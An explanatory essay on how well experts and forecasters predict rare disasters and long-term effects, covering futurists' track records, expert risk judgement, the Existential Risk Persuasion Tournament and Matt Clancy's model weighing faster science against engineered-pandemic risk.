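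Accuracy scores are a poor guide to who is right about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten independent disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 5 percent chance, and the true chance is 5 percent. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the forecaster who said 1 percent gets the better score. The forecaster who said 5 percent scores better only if at least one happens.

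### Futurists and their big ideas

The blogger Dan Luu made a similar comparison among professional futurists. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid selecting them by their results, and checked predictions old enough to judge. None of them did well. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, scored 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

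Luu found that the poor forecasters applied a few big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially, and seldom examined their past mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He extrapolated from a rise of "almost a half a year every year" without asking what was causing it. The true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which can't go on forever.

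For contrast, Luu had to pick some accurate forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. The forecasters included the programmer Steve Yegge, with 50 percent accuracy, and the early leaders of Microsoft, whose forecasts were too vague about timing to score but gave a good picture of what was coming. They knew their subjects in depth. Luu also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mainly for betting against other people's rash predictions. That is a sensible way to win bets, but it provides little evidence of whether Caplan could spot a real upheaval.

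Luu's conclusion fits Tetlock's and Pool's finding that the best telephone forecasters considered the technology and its market together. None of this evidence concerns safety directly, but a related case does. It appears in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser, 2013), a set of emails published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick whether anyone had ever usefully foreseen or steered events decades away.

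One of Sinick's cases was Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In the 1940s Wiener expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a slump far worse than the Great Depression, and he tried to persuade trade unions to resist it. Sinick judged him a hedgehog who relied on one strong argument, overlooked how markets adjust and hardly changed his mind as evidence came in. But Sinick based this mostly on a summary of Wiener's views and had not read Tetlock's book, so the case at best illustrates Tetlock's finding.

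### What specialists can know

Reasoning from a single mechanism does work in some cases. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander's *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017) reviewed research on how well experts judge the risk of major accidents. It concluded that expert judgement may deserve special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms". Engineers can calculate how a fire will spread or whether a beam will hold because a few physical laws from one field determine the answer. Their advantage shrinks when it is unclear what the calculation should include. As an example, Rae and Alexander say that predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is very different from predicting how governments will respond.

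Sinick's study of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius shows that someone can predict a physical effect fairly well and still misjudge its consequences. In 1896 Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and according to Muehlhauser his estimate was within 2°C of modern ones. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he wrongly expected the warming to be good for humanity. Sinick pointed out that anyone who had burned more coal to bring about those benefits would have done harm. In a later forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser wrote that his impression from reading many old predictions was that futurists judge feasibility fairly well but show little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. Wise's count of American predictions is consistent with that impression.

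Experts also need feedback, as Rae and Alexander point out. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who estimates the chance of a once-in-10,000-years accident may never find out whether the estimate was right. In 1975 a report led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that American nuclear reactors would suffer core damage about once in 20,000 years of operation. The accident at Three Mile Island happened after the reactors had run for a combined total of about 500 years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that soon would have been about 2.5 percent. Sinick found that the report had not covered the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, so the estimate may have been sound for the designs Rasmussen studied but still have misled people about the industry as a whole.

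Reference-class reasoning has a similar weakness. Past cases are a good guide when there are many of them and the new case resembles them. Rae and Alexander argue that experts judging rare accidents have too few past cases, and that the ones they know may differ from the situation they are judging. The experts then become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Choosing the wrong reference class can also mislead people about a forecast's quality. Sinick at first dismissed *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that growth in the use of resources could lead to collapse, because the four people who wrote it were about 30 or younger and had few achievements. He reversed his opinion after reading most of the book. It makes few firm predictions and discusses at length an objection he had thought it missed, that people can replace scarce resources with others.

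Multi-channel reasoning breaks a risk into parts, which makes the argument easier to check and lets different specialists judge the parts they know. But the breakdown may be wrong, and each part adds a chance of misunderstanding. Rae and Alexander found much better evidence for the simpler step of averaging several people's estimates. The average is almost always at least as accurate as the estimate of one expert chosen from the group, and they found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining estimates do better.

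### Predicting the direction of an effect

Randomised trials include a group of similar people who did not get the treatment, which the history of technology lacks. Researchers can therefore use these trials to check whether experts correctly predicted the direction of an effect.

Doctors usually test a new treatment because they hope it will be better than the old one. A 2012 review for the medical organisation Cochrane, by Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues, found that new treatments turned out better only slightly more than half the time. There is a good reason why this is close to chance, which is that doctors should run such trials only when they are unsure which treatment is better.

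Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked 137 cancer specialists for the chance that each of five trials in their own field would reach its main goal. The specialists knew roughly how often trials succeed, giving an average of 34 percent when the true figure was 40 percent. But their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent. Given one successful trial and one unsuccessful trial, they would have rated the successful one higher only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

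Specialists in human behaviour have had similar trouble. In 2021 Katy Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes that scientists had designed to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Only 45 percent produced a statistically significant increase in visits, and independent judges could not predict which would be most effective. Some of the other programmes may have had effects too small to detect, so the designers got the direction right at least 45 percent of the time.

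Experts do better when they have earlier results to examine. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled forecasts of whether 103 published social science findings would replicate, meaning that other researchers who repeated the work would find a result in the same direction. About half replicated. Researchers betting in prediction markets got 73 percent right, partly because findings with weak statistics in the original paper were less likely to replicate.

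*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes a survey by Rhys (2023) of forecasts about the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. Academics who studied the subject were no more accurate in their best guesses than superforecasters, generalists who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. The superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the true result.

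All these tests concern single effects that were measurable within a few years. Predicting a technology's overall effect should be harder, so the hit rate for that is probably below 73 percent. The studies also contain little information about how the experts reasoned, apart from the use of past frequencies, so they can't show whether experts predict the direction of an effect better when they consider several channels than when they consider a single mechanism.

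### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chances of disasters up to 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups and revised their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on short-term questions and for predicting what other participants would say.

Specialists and superforecasters still disagreed after months of debate. In the final round, the median specialist gave a 10.25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 percent. The gap was much wider for extinction. Clancy calculated from the forecasts that specialists put the yearly risk of extinction from such pathogens 143 times higher than superforecasters did. These numbers are uncertain because only 14 of the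 specialists worked on biological threats.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

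Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, and specialists 24.6 percent. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent.

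Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

These results are good evidence that assuming continuity works for slow-moving subjects over a few years, but they also show that it can fail when a field speeds up. The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, and the most accurate participants did not lean towards either side. A forecaster who underestimated progress on AI tests may therefore not be underestimating AI's dangers.

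*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on the tournament, says that the tournament's long-range estimates "read more like opinion polls". A forecast for 2100 depends on many events in between, and nobody has practiced forecasting that far ahead and received feedback on the results. Rae and Alexander had raised a related doubt about superforecasters in general. Superforecasters succeeded mostly on political questions in the news, so they may simply know a lot about current affairs.

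Older forecasts can't easily fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many are too vague to score, and that even a study the organization commissioned on the subject was hard to learn from. The next large group of tournament questions can't be scored until 2030.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Quantitative models can correct some common errors. A 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war means a 63 percent chance over a century, but Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. In Tetlock's original study, statistical models fitted to past data also did better than any group of experts. But those models predicted frequent events, and the numbers in a model of a new danger have to come from somewhere other than past data.

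Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. Clancy compared the expected future with one in which all science stops for a year, which would delay both the benefits and the danger.

A simplified version considers a parent who cares equally about one child and one grandchild. If science continues, the child lives through one more year of danger, with a chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. The grandchild would then never be born, so the expected cost is 2*d* lifetimes. In return, the grandchild's life is 0.125 percent better because of higher income and 0.261 percent better because of longer life. Science is worth it if:

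2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

which means that *d* has to be below about 0.19 percent a year. In the version with the most realistic treatment of health, the limit is 0.13 percent. Both groups in the tournament expected much less danger than that.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of extinction from one | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
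| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does harm | About 19,000 years | About 95 years |

(The last row measures value in years of the present world population's wellbeing.)

Clancy's total includes income as well as safety. But in the specialists' forecasts, the health benefits alone outweigh the deaths from pandemics, by 23 units to 18. Assuming the danger starts immediately instead of in 15 years makes little difference.

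Extinction can reverse the result because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy therefore subtracts a further loss, roughly the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the long-run future. With the superforecasters' estimates, the table implies that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present wellbeing. If the future is worth 1,000 years of that wellbeing, the expected loss is only about 0.6 days, so faster science is good. With the specialists' estimates, a year of science is worth about 8 days and the expected loss is 83 days, so faster science is bad. For anyone who values the future at between about 95 and 19,000 years of present wellbeing, whether faster science is good depends on whose estimate of extinction risk is right.

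Clancy thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the superforecasters are more accurate than the specialists. Participants who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates, which suggests that they understood the opposing arguments and still disagreed. The participants most worried about AI also rated natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, 14 times as likely as the least worried did, so general pessimism may have influenced their answers. Specialists had also overestimated danger before. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, the specialists' median estimate implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and Clancy counted only one.

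That last piece of evidence is weak, because even if 2.75 attacks was the right expectation, there was about a 24 percent chance of seeing one or none. Clancy also wrote before the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. Those scores don't support a general preference for superforecasters, and the specialists were more accurate on AI, which could make engineered viruses easier to produce.

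Even if the specialists are right about the danger, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that scientists have already made the necessary discoveries, in which case slowing science would achieve nothing. He also sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would bring protection sooner. Combined with a 25 percent chance that the specialists are right, this leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5). If faster science had no effect on extinction in the other 94 percent of cases, that 6 percent would still make it harmful for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. If it reduced the risk in some of those cases, the threshold would be higher.

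Clancy declines to make this calculation because he distrusts models that go so far beyond past experience. He describes his own model as more like a thought experiment. He recommends funding both faster science and protection against its dangers, as separate goals.
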